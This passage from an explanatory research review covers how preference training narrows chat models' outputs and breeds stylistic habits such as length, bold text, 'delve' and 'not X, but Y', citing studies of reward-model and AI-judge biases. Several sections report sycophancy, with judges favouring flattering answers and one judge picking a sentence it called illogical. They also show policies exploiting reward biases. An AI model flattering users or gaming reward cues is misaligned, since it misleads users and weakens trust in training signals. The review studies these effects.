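The same formula also has a consequence that seems to count against narrowing. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) proves this for a system in which one model learns to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another learns to catch them. It presents the KL penalty as a protection against mode collapse.

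Both results are correct. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still mathematically possible, but no user will ever see it. Juneja and colleagues show that no answer disappears completely, but their result does not rule out mode collapse.

### Training without a penalty

If β is zero, the objective is the expected reward. Any policy that gives only top-scoring answers is then optimal, however it divides its probability among them. If two answers tie for the top score, always giving the first earns the same expected reward as alternating between them, so the objective doesn't determine which policy training will reach.

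Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training pushes towards the lopsided policies. They simplify the problem to a direct choice among a fixed set of answers. The policy has one adjustable number per answer, and training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

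d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The probabilities on the right-hand side create a feedback loop. If two answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets the larger update, which makes it even more common.

Suppose a policy starts with probabilities of 50% and 30% for two good answers, which each earn a reward of 1, and 20% for a bad answer, which earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The update signal pᵢaᵢ is 0.10 for the first and 0.06 for the second. When the bad answer has fallen to 1%, the equation gives the good answers 78% and 21%. When it has fallen to 0.1%, they are at 90% and 10%. The optimum with a KL penalty would keep the good answers at their starting ratio of 5 to 3, however rare the bad answer became.

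Sinha and colleagues identify a real mechanism but overstate its speed. They say the ratio between answers grows exponentially. In this example, the advantage of both good answers shrinks as the bad one disappears, because the average reward approaches 1, so the ratio keeps growing but more and more slowly. If all the answers had earned the same reward from the beginning, every advantage would have been zero and the probabilities would not have changed.

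They also say that a KL penalty only opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. That is too pessimistic for tied answers at the optimum, where any positive β preserves the reference ratio, but it may well be right for a training run of ordinary length. When β is 0.001, the pull back to the reference ratio is weak, and training may end before it has much effect. Chance differences in which answers the model samples can then grow. This could account for the runs that settled on a single number even though both numbers earned the same reward.

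Their solution divides each answer's reward by the fraction of the sampled group that gave the same answer, so an answer no longer gains from being common. On a test grid with four equally good targets, GRPO concentrated on one, while the modified version found all four. The method depends on recognising when two outputs are the same answer, which is easy for positions on a grid but hard for essays. If a group's eight essays all differ in wording, each has a share of one eighth, so the correction has no effect unless a program first sorts them by idea or style.

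### Typicality bias

So far, the reward has had no systematic connection with what the reference model already writes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose such a connection. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to trust what is easy to process. If raters have the same tendency, they will prefer conventional text when quality is equal. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they represent it by splitting the reward into

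r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y|x) + ε(x).

The first term is the answer's actual usefulness. The second is the bonus for typical text, with α as its strength and the reference model's log probability as the measure of typicality. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels at the optimum. Dividing α ln π_ref by β and exponentiating it gives π_ref raised to the power α/β, so the optimum becomes

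π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

When several answers are equally useful, training raises their reference probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them. If α equals β, the power is 2. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, or about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after rescaling. If α is four times β, the power is 5, and the leading answer's probability rises to about 0.92.

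Equally useful answers keep their old proportions unless the reward has a typicality bias, which favours whichever answer was already most common. To counter this narrowing, GX-Chen and colleagues propose a bonus for rare answers. It amounts to setting α to −β, which makes the power zero and the good answers equally likely.

### How large is the bias?

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tests whether raters tended to rate the answer that was more probable under a base model as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points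 higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

The estimates are clearly above zero, but they can't go directly into the formula because the theory uses the log probability of the whole answer, while the estimates use the average per token. For 200-token answers, a per-token α of 0.57 becomes 0.57/200, or about 0.003, in the formula. With β at 0.1, the power is then only 1.03, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 hardly change. With β at 0.001, the power is 3.9, which raises the leading answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.86. The data therefore support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

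Answers matched for correctness can still differ in other aspects of quality. A clearer or better organised answer may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful, so part of α may reflect usefulness rather than a preference for familiar text. In a broader check with five base models and four preference datasets, the base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, always above chance, but this check did not match answers for correctness. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, so a link between preference and typicality doesn't have to come from human psychology.

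### Asking for several answers at once

If a model has collapsed onto its most typical answer, asking for several answers at once might restore some variety. The most typical response to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes it is a list of different ones. In verbalized sampling, the prompt also asks the model to state a probability for each.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this last step matters in theory. Drawing at random from a plain list gives every item the same chance, but sampling by the stated probabilities could reproduce the reference model's distribution. The proof assumes that the model has collapsed completely and can report the reference probabilities accurately. The error in the result is no larger than the error in the reported probabilities.

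The tests covered poems, stories and jokes, with models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows variety in meaning, measured as 100 times the mean embedding distance between answers.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

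Verbalized sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer. Quality scores from an AI judge dropped by 1 to 3 points out of 100. In a separate test, the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. A suitable prompt could therefore still produce the other answers after preference training.

By the figures in the table, asking for a list alone achieved 59% to 89% of the gain. Human judges saw the same pattern for jokes but not for stories. They rated the variety of pairs of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities, so the probabilities added little. For stories the ratings were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so nearly all of the gain came when probabilities were added.

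*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later reported less favourable results for verbalized sampling, which performed about as well as or worse than a prompt that simply asked for all the answers in one list. The test used simple questions with many possible answers and measured coverage, the percentage of those answers that a model produced. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% with the plain list and 68.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 79.2%.

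Much of that gap came from where the instruction appeared. The original method puts the instruction in the system prompt, and the plain list also did badly there, with 68.1% for GPT-4o and 72.0% for Llama. With both instructions in the ordinary prompt, verbalized sampling was 5.5 points behind the plain list for GPT-4o and 1.3 points ahead for Llama. Asking for probabilities made no consistent difference to coverage. The comparison used simple questions, which are very different from stories, so it doesn't overturn the human ratings for creative writing.

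Neither set of results provides much evidence about whether typicality bias caused the collapse. A model writing a list has its earlier items in context and can avoid repeating them. That would help just as much if the model had lost variety through SFT or a noisy reward as if it had lost variety because raters liked familiar text.

### Which habit will appear?

All of these results take the reward and reference model as given. They describe how strongly training would amplify a habit, but they don't predict whether that habit will be writing about lighthouses, using em dashes or ending with a summary.

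The starting frequency matters as much as the raters' tastes. Suppose raters favour a second habit at the same odds of 1.25, but the reference model shows it in only 0.01% of its answers. With β at 0.05, the second habit rises to 0.9%, while the closing summary, which starts at 1%, rises to 47%. A user would notice the closing summary but probably never the second habit, although the raters like both equally. The formula doesn't explain why the starting frequencies differ.

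Typicality bias makes the somewhat more specific prediction that, among equally useful answers, training will favour the one the reference model already gave most often. The resulting habits can be rare in human writing, because the prediction depends on what is typical for the model and the prompt at hand. But typicality bias could have contributed to the overuse of "Elias" only if the name was already a leading choice before preference training, and the theory doesn't explain how the name became one.

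The formula also has a separate optimum for each prompt, so it can't predict whether a habit will spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded, which depends on how the network generalises. To predict a stylistic attractor from the formula alone, you would need to know the habit's starting frequency and its effect on the reward for each kind of prompt where it might appear.

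## Which styles do raters and reward models favour?

How a stylistic habit affects the reward is the easiest part of the causal claim to test, because you only need a reward model and some answers to score. Most of the work so far has studied length, formatting and a small set of overused words.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models and policies on three preference datasets. The labels in WebGPT came from human raters, those in Stack from votes on technical answers, and those in RLCD from prompting a language model for one good answer and one bad one. The chosen answer was the longer one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. These imbalances are mild, but when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67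 for RLCD. The reward models had learned little from most of the pairs, and their confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, even when the shorter one was labelled as better.

Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

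Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and peaked at a target number of tokens. AI judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward, and the results on the other two datasets were just as close. The judges may favour length themselves, but the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the WebGPT comparisons, despite being longer on average (141 tokens against 118). Training on length alone must therefore have changed something else, and the researchers suggest that the answers became more descriptive.

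No correction worked on all three datasets. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens but also lowered the reward. Training with a direct length penalty failed on two datasets. Balancing the preference data by length worked well on Stack. The policy's answers there became shorter than the SFT model's, and AI judges preferred them to those from the standard run. On WebGPT, the same balancing produced a reward model that was right only 52.6% of the time, and on RLCD the correlation with length stayed at 0.62.

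*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found length bias in five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. Debiasing can also overcorrect. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), one method raised a reward model's accuracy on hard test items from 42.0% to 54.3% but lowered it on easy items from 87.6% to 74.0%. A cruder version that targeted only length reached 72.0% on the hard items but fell to 46.3% on the easy ones. This would make sense if the better answer tends to be longer in the easy items and shorter in the hard ones.

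### Testing one feature at a time

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and score doesn't show that the reward model favours length itself. A minimal-pair test is meant to separate the effects of length and information.

To test whether a reward model favours a feature, such as a closing summary, a researcher collects answers to a range of prompts and makes a second version of each that differs only in whether it has a summary. The reward model scores both versions, and the researcher records how often the one with the summary scores higher and the average difference between the scores. Both figures are useful because a summary can raise most scores and still lower the average. If it adds 0.1 to the score of 55% of answers and takes 1.0 off the other 45%, the average falls by about 0.4. People then judge the same pairs, which shows whether they share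 the reward model's preference.

Editing an answer to change its style may also change its content or fluency. Suppose an answer scores 2.0, and a language model rewrites it to add a summary. The new version scores 1.9, so the summary seems to lower the score by 0.1. But the rewriting may have made the whole answer duller. To check this, the language model rewrites the new version to remove the summary. If the result scores 1.7, the summary raised the score by 0.2 and the rewriting lowered it by 0.3. This correction assumes that the second rewrite does no further damage.

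The other weakness is that a preference in the reward need not appear in the policy. In one of their corrections, Singhal and colleagues added training pairs that ranked an answer to the prompt above an answer to a different prompt. On RLCD, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.67 to 0.43, but the answers after PPO were longer, averaging 112 tokens compared with 94 in the standard run.

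### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

Formatting suits minimal pairs because it can often be removed without changing the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, began with correlations in existing preference data. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, 38.8% of the preferred answers contained a list, against 31.7% of the others. For bold text, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%, and in a dataset judged by GPT-4 they were 42.8% and 16.8%. Better models may use more formatting, so these gaps don't isolate its effect on preferences.

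They then took 200 answers with each kind of formatting, removed the formatting, and had several preference models compare the two versions. The table shows how often the formatted version won, with ties counted as half a win, so 50% means no preference.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
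| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

Four of the five reward models strongly favour bold text, but they disagree completely about emojis, so whether preference training encourages emojis depends on the reward model. People did not judge these pairs, so the evidence that human raters like lists and bold text for their own sake remains correlational.

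Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also traced how a bias in preference data reaches a policy. They removed all examples of a format from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's win rate for answers with lists rose from 51.0% to 77.5%, and its win rate for answers with bold text rose from 57.5% to 88.0%.

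Next, they used four reward models to rank answers from the same Llama 3 chat model, and trained a copy of the model on each set of rankings with DPO. All four copies used more bold text and lists than the original, even the copy whose reward model was trained on preference data containing neither format. The copy whose reward model was trained on data with extra bold text used more bold than the copy whose data had neither format. Since the runs differed only in the reward, this is direct evidence that a reward can produce a style, although the researchers had planted the bias. In a separate experiment with a different starting model, PPO and repeated rounds of DPO amplified the formats more than a single round of DPO. Both methods keep scoring new answers as the policy changes, so they can exploit a bias further.

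Zhang, Xiong and colleagues largely removed a reward model's bias towards bold text and lists with little change in benchmark accuracy. They split the score into one part for quality and another for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality part and the amount of bold text or lists. Win rates fell from 89.0% to 50.5% for bold text and from 92.5% to 53.0% for lists. Deleting all pairs with these formats also removed the bias, but discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Corrections for other biases may not help with format. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, had a win rate of 84.0% for lists, compared with 68.5% for FsfairX.

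### Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features, most of them harder to change in isolation: length, structure (such as lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). GPT-4o answered 100 questions for each feature, rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote the result to weaken it. Four reward models, three AI judges and human raters compared the two rewrites, with three human votes on each pair. Three of the researchers cast the votes for vagueness because those questions required expertise.

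The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in just under half of pairs (47.5%), but people chose it in only 20.9%, so the reward models penalised jargon less than people did. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. The AI judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

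Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise in the human votes. The published agreement rates imply that, leaving out ties, all three voters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. The difference between 60.1% and 33.7% for length is stronger evidence than the overall disagreement rate, because noise in individual votes tends to average out.

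The edits also changed more than the intended feature. In the paper's example for length, the short answer lists benefits of exercise, while the long one adds new information, that jogging or cycling should last at least 30 minutes a day. In the appendix, the GPT-4o prompt for removing structure is an instruction to remove agreeable language instead. This may be a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

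All four reward models had trained on the Skywork dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the source of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list-like structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. The underlying language model may also contribute, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that reward models built on different base models had different biases even when the preference data was the same.

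To correct the biases, they took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added that feature to the rejected answer, and retrained the reward models to prefer the chosen answer. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the reward models preferred the version with the feature and how often they disagreed with people.

| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
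|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

The reward models' disagreement with people clearly fell only for jargon and vagueness. It rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which could be chance but is also consistent with the design, since the new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer. The reward models already liked structure about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less, so training them further against either would move them away from human preferences. Scores on a general benchmark barely changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected reward models, so they can't say whether a chat model's style would have changed.

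### Do raters like "delve"?

The best-known overused words come from scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason. "Delves", for example, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. When ChatGPT-3.5 wrote abstracts, it also overused 21 of the 50 words they picked out.

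They considered possible causes including the pre-training data, fine-tuning examples, the model's architecture and algorithms, an association between these words and scientific writing, and human feedback. The words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, which counts against the idea that the model merely copies their frequency in its pre-training data. The words were also not especially common in any regional variety of English, although some commentators had traced "delve" to raters in countries such as Nigeria.

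To test the later stages of training, Juzek and Ward gave human and ChatGPT abstracts to two versions of Llama 2 and measured each model's entropy per word, which they treat as a measure of surprise. The base model scored about the same on both (1.616 for human text and 1.633 for ChatGPT's), while the chat version scored 1.051 on human text and 0.886 on ChatGPT's. Architecture can't explain the difference, because the two versions share it. But the chat version had been through both SFT and RLHF, so the test can't separate their effects. It also can't tie the difference to the 21 words the study focuses on, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many other ways.

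They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference could easily have been chance. They clearly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they associated the word with AI. The pairs had the weakness described earlier, since ChatGPT had to include the words whether or not they fitted, and words that don't fit make an abstract worse.

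The follow-up by Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a better design. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 each continued 9,853 half-finished abstracts. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the base model 0.6 times, an 84-fold difference. The exact ratio means little because the base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The broader pattern is more reliable. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors did.

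For the new experiment, the researchers had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of each abstract without telling it which words to use. For 30 abstracts, they then paired two versions of similar length, one with many of the words from the Llama comparison and one with few. They excluded any version with "delve" or another well-known AI word, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters like "delve". Companies often recruit raters in the Global South, so the researchers recruited about 90% of the participants from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. After they excluded nearly half of the 400 participants, 4,039 ratings remained.

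The version with more of the overused words won 52.4% of the time. In pairs of abstracts where that version contained "nuanced", it won only 46.6% of the time, even though "nuanced" had the largest increase of any word.

The statistical evidence for a preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test gives p < 0.01 but treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair had about 135 ratings. They fitted a model that accounts for this and report a z-score of 33.2, but that score compares 52.4% with zero. Comparing it with 50%, which would mean no preference, gives a z-score of about 1.5 with the same standard error. Chance could easily produce a score that size.

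If the preference is real, it could have a large effect despite being small. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 are about 1.10 to 1. Under the formula for the best possible policy, a β of 0.05 would multiply the odds of the wordier style by about 7, and a β of 0.02 by about 120. But the versions differed in several words, so we can't infer the effect of any single word from this.

Juzek and Ward conclude that human feedback could be a primary source of the overuse, but they don't claim to have established it as the cause. The tuned Llama model had also learned to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers. They argue that none of these is known to cause overuse of words, but instruction tuning can do so if another chat model wrote the examples. The counted words may also have appeared alongside other features of AI writing that influenced the participants. Companies don't disclose enough about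 their raters and feedback data for outsiders to check whether the experiment resembles actual training.

### Newer audits of reward models and AI judges

Plausible guesses about what a reward model favours are often wrong. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, had GPT-4o propose features to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. They then tested whether adding each feature to the lower-scoring answer raised its score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's proposals passed both tests. Smaller models trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%. Some of the failures may reflect bad edits, but a feature's plausibility is weak evidence that a reward model favours it.

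Fein and colleagues found several biases besides length in the five reward models they studied, including sycophancy, overconfidence, and a preference for the styles of particular models. The last could contribute to convergence, since training with a reward that favours one model's style may teach that style to other models. Their correction reduced the simpler biases without making the rewards less accurate, but it worked less well on others.

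AI judges have similar problems. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of the research, lists their preferences for longer answers, for the answer shown first, and for answers from the judge's own model family. The usual remedies are to adjust for length, show the answers in more than one order, and use judges from a different family.

High benchmark scores don't rule out such biases, because the benchmarks contain surface cues too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a common test for reward models, for features that predict which answer is marked as better. In the safety questions, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161, and every answer with that cue was preferred. A reward model could get many of these questions right by recognising the apology.

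## Does preference training explain the "not X, but Y" habit?

A sentence like "This isn't a course, it's a journey" rejects one idea to assert another. Many readers now treat the pattern as a sign of chatbot writing. It is harder to study than length or bold text because the same words can clear up a misunderstanding in one place and add nothing in another. In October 2026, two research teams looked for the source of the habit, one in English and one in Mandarin. Both found reward models that score it higher, but they seem to disagree about whether preference training strengthened it in an open model they both studied.

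### An old figure of speech

Epanorthosis, from the Greek for "a further straightening", is the rhetorical term for deliberately correcting one's own words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* traces it to Roman oratory. In a speech against the conspirator Catiline, Cicero complains that the man is still alive, then corrects himself with the stronger complaint that he even comes into the Senate. Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in the first century, observed that apparent second thoughts make a speech sound unprepared, so the speaker seems less calculating to the judge.

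In 1827 the French rhetorician Pierre Fontanier defined epanorthosis as going back over what one has said to strengthen, soften or retract it. He classed it as a figure of thought, which means that it can take many different wordings, such as "Not only X, but Y", "X, or rather, Y" and "X? No. Y". A program that searches for particular wordings will miss some uses and count some phrases that aren't epanorthosis. When *Artificial Epanorthosis* checked such a program on Italian text, 82% of its hits in model writing were genuine, but only 17% of its hits in human writing were. False hits like these inflate the human baseline and make a model's overuse look smaller than it is.

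Cicero corrects something he has just said himself, whereas chatbots often deny an X that nobody has said. For example, the model denied that the journey was a course, though no one had suggested it was.

### "Rather than" in research papers

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counted several such contrasts in 4,744 research papers on language technology from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words. "Instead of" and "as opposed to" became rarer, but authors replacing them with "rather than" could explain less than a tenth of the increase.

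Nobody knows how much of the 2026 papers chatbots wrote, so Zamaraeva and colleagues had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. In 200 papers from 2019, the original authors used "rather than" 0.11 times per 1,000 words. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used it 0.08 times, while the much newer GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol used it 1.62 and 1.98 times. Three recent Claude models, working from a smaller set of the same papers, ranged from 0.72 to 0.89. The newer models have the habit and GPT-4o does not, at least for this phrase and this kind of writing.

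### Do raters reward it?

Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed four public datasets to find out whether preference data could have taught models the phrase. AI judges rated the answers in UltraFeedback and in the data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, while people rated those in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The last four columns of the table give odds ratios, adjusted for length. A value of 1.37 means that an answer's odds of being chosen were 1.37 times as high if it contained the form. The other columns show how often each form appears per 1,000 words of the research papers.

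| Form | Papers, 2019 | Papers, 2026 | UltraFeedback (AI) | Tülu 3 (AI) | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.134 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| X, not Y | 0.049 | 0.201 | 1.24 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| not only X but Y | 0.079 | 0.119 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| not X but Y | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| instead of | 0.165 | 0.105 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.31 |

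People favoured answers with "rather than" more than AI judges did. Preferences of this size would be enough to create a habit if training optimised hard for them. But the odds ratios are a poor guide to which forms spread. "Not only X but Y" has the most consistent support across the four datasets, yet its rate in papers rose by only 50%. The human raters also favoured "instead of", which became rarer. Because of this mismatch, the public data can't explain why "rather than" in particular became so much more common. The mismatch doesn't refute the reward explanation, though, because commercial developers may use datasets unlike these.

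Adjusting for length also leaves many other differences between answers uncontrolled. An answer that weighs two options will probably contain more contrasts than one that ignores the alternatives, and raters may prefer it only because it is more careful.

Minimal pairs deal with part of this problem. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences with "rather than" from their research papers and deleted the clause it introduced. "We report the median rather than the mean" would become "We report the median". All four Skywork reward models they tested gave the full sentences a higher score on average. Length could explain some of this difference, so the researchers also replaced the deleted clause with one of the same length that made no contrast, such as "for every language tested". Adding the replacement raised the score by 54% to 70% as much as adding the original clause did, depending on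 the reward model. The original sentence still scored higher than the version with the replacement in 67% to 71% of cases.

This is better evidence than the odds ratios, but it probably overstates the reward models' preference for contrasts. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the replacement clauses to fit sentences that someone else had built around a contrast, and an edited sentence can read less naturally than an intact one. For the 90 sentences from 2019 papers, only two of the four reward models clearly preferred the original to the replacement. The smaller sample could explain this weaker result, but part of the preference could also have been for the generally chatbot-like wording of the 2026 sentences.

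### Does honesty sound like "rather than"?

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that training might encourage contrasts because developers want models to be honest and avoid overclaiming. An easy way to seem careful is to name a stronger claim and decline to make it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". They call this a disavowal.

The UltraFeedback dataset allowed a test of part of the idea. Its creators generated 256,000 answers with system prompts that asked for a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups is an effect of the instruction. Asking for honesty instead of helpfulness raised the odds of two phrases that correct a claim, "rather than" by 15% and "not X but Y" by 34%. It lowered the odds of "not only X but Y", which amplifies a claim, by 32%.

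The effect on "rather than" is small, and the models date from 2023. More importantly, an instruction changes what a finished model writes, while the theory is about what training rewards. Two other results count against the theory. Asking models to state their confidence, the most direct request for calibration, did not make any of these forms more common. The AI judges of UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 explicitly rated honesty, but they favored "rather than" less than the human raters did.

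### The Mandarin study

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied *bushi X, ershi Y*, the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models answered 1,061 Chinese prompts and used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human texts. The human figure is based on only 38 uses, in essays, exam solutions and community answers to other questions. But the search program accepted more variants in the human texts than in the models' answers, which would tend to understate the models' excess.

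Peng and colleagues also asked whether each use was needed. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but the disk." If the user has just said that a faster CPU didn't help, the correction addresses something the user raised. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the chatbot has introduced an alternative only to reject it. If the answer has already ruled out the CPU, the correction is redundant. The researchers called a use defective if it was false or attributed a view to someone who didn't hold it, optional if it was correct but unneeded, and substantive if the context called for it.

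Of 307 uses by the commercial models, 52.8% were optional, 45.9% substantive and 1.3% defective. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the uses, and the team audited the labels. The categories require much judgement, and two people with linguistics training agreed on 77 of 100 cases. In the human texts, 11 of 33 uses were labelled optional and 21 substantive, but nobody reviewed these automated labels.

Unneeded uses are only part of the excess. If each model's share of substantive uses was close to the overall 45.9%, the models produced substantive uses 1.8 to 6.7 times as densely as people did, so filtering out every unneeded use would still leave the models above the human rate.

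Peng and colleagues then tested five reward models with two kinds of edit. One reversed the order, turning "not X, but Y" into "Y, not X". For optional uses, FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. ArmoRM had a weaker preference for the original order, and InternLM2 preferred the reversed order. The first three models' preference persisted when the researchers kept only pairs that another model had scored identically on every aspect of general quality.

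The reversed version still rejects X, so this comparison shows a preference for word order. Deleting the rejected alternative and keeping only Y is a more relevant test of whether a reward encourages models to reject alternatives at all. On the pairs of equal quality, FsfairX, Skywork and ArmoRM chose the original in 68% to 69% of comparisons that weren't ties, while OffsetBias and InternLM2 were close to even. But deletion also shortens the answer. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that more than half of the benefit of a "rather than" clause came from having any clause of that length, and the Mandarin test didn't control for this.

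In the Mandarin study, two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, preferred answers that kept an unneeded correction to answers without it, Claude clearly and GPT slightly. Neither favoured the construction more when the context called for it. One answer about Lionel Messi's World Cup title denied that the title was a matter of finally winning, though nobody had said it was. Claude described the sentence as slightly illogical but chose it anyway because it read smoothly and passionately. Claude had also done the first round of labelling, so it could often recognise an unneeded correction when instructed to look for one, but it gave this no weight when judging which answer was better. A developer who used such a judge to rank answers would reward the construction whether or not it was useful.

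### Two results for the same model

Both teams also looked at Tülu 3 8B, which is useful because its developers released checkpoints from after SFT, DPO and a final RLVR stage. The two teams' results support different conclusions.

| | Zamaraeva and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Mandarin |
| Task | Write a research paper from its title and abstract | Answer prompts from four benchmarks |
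| Form | "rather than" | *bushi X, ershi Y* |
| Prompts | 100 | 1,061 |
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.1 or 0.7, depending on the prompt |
| Change from SFT to DPO | From 0.04 to 0.09 per 1,000 words for 2019 sources, and from 0.44 to 0.22 for 2026 sources | Up by 0.154 per 10,000 characters |

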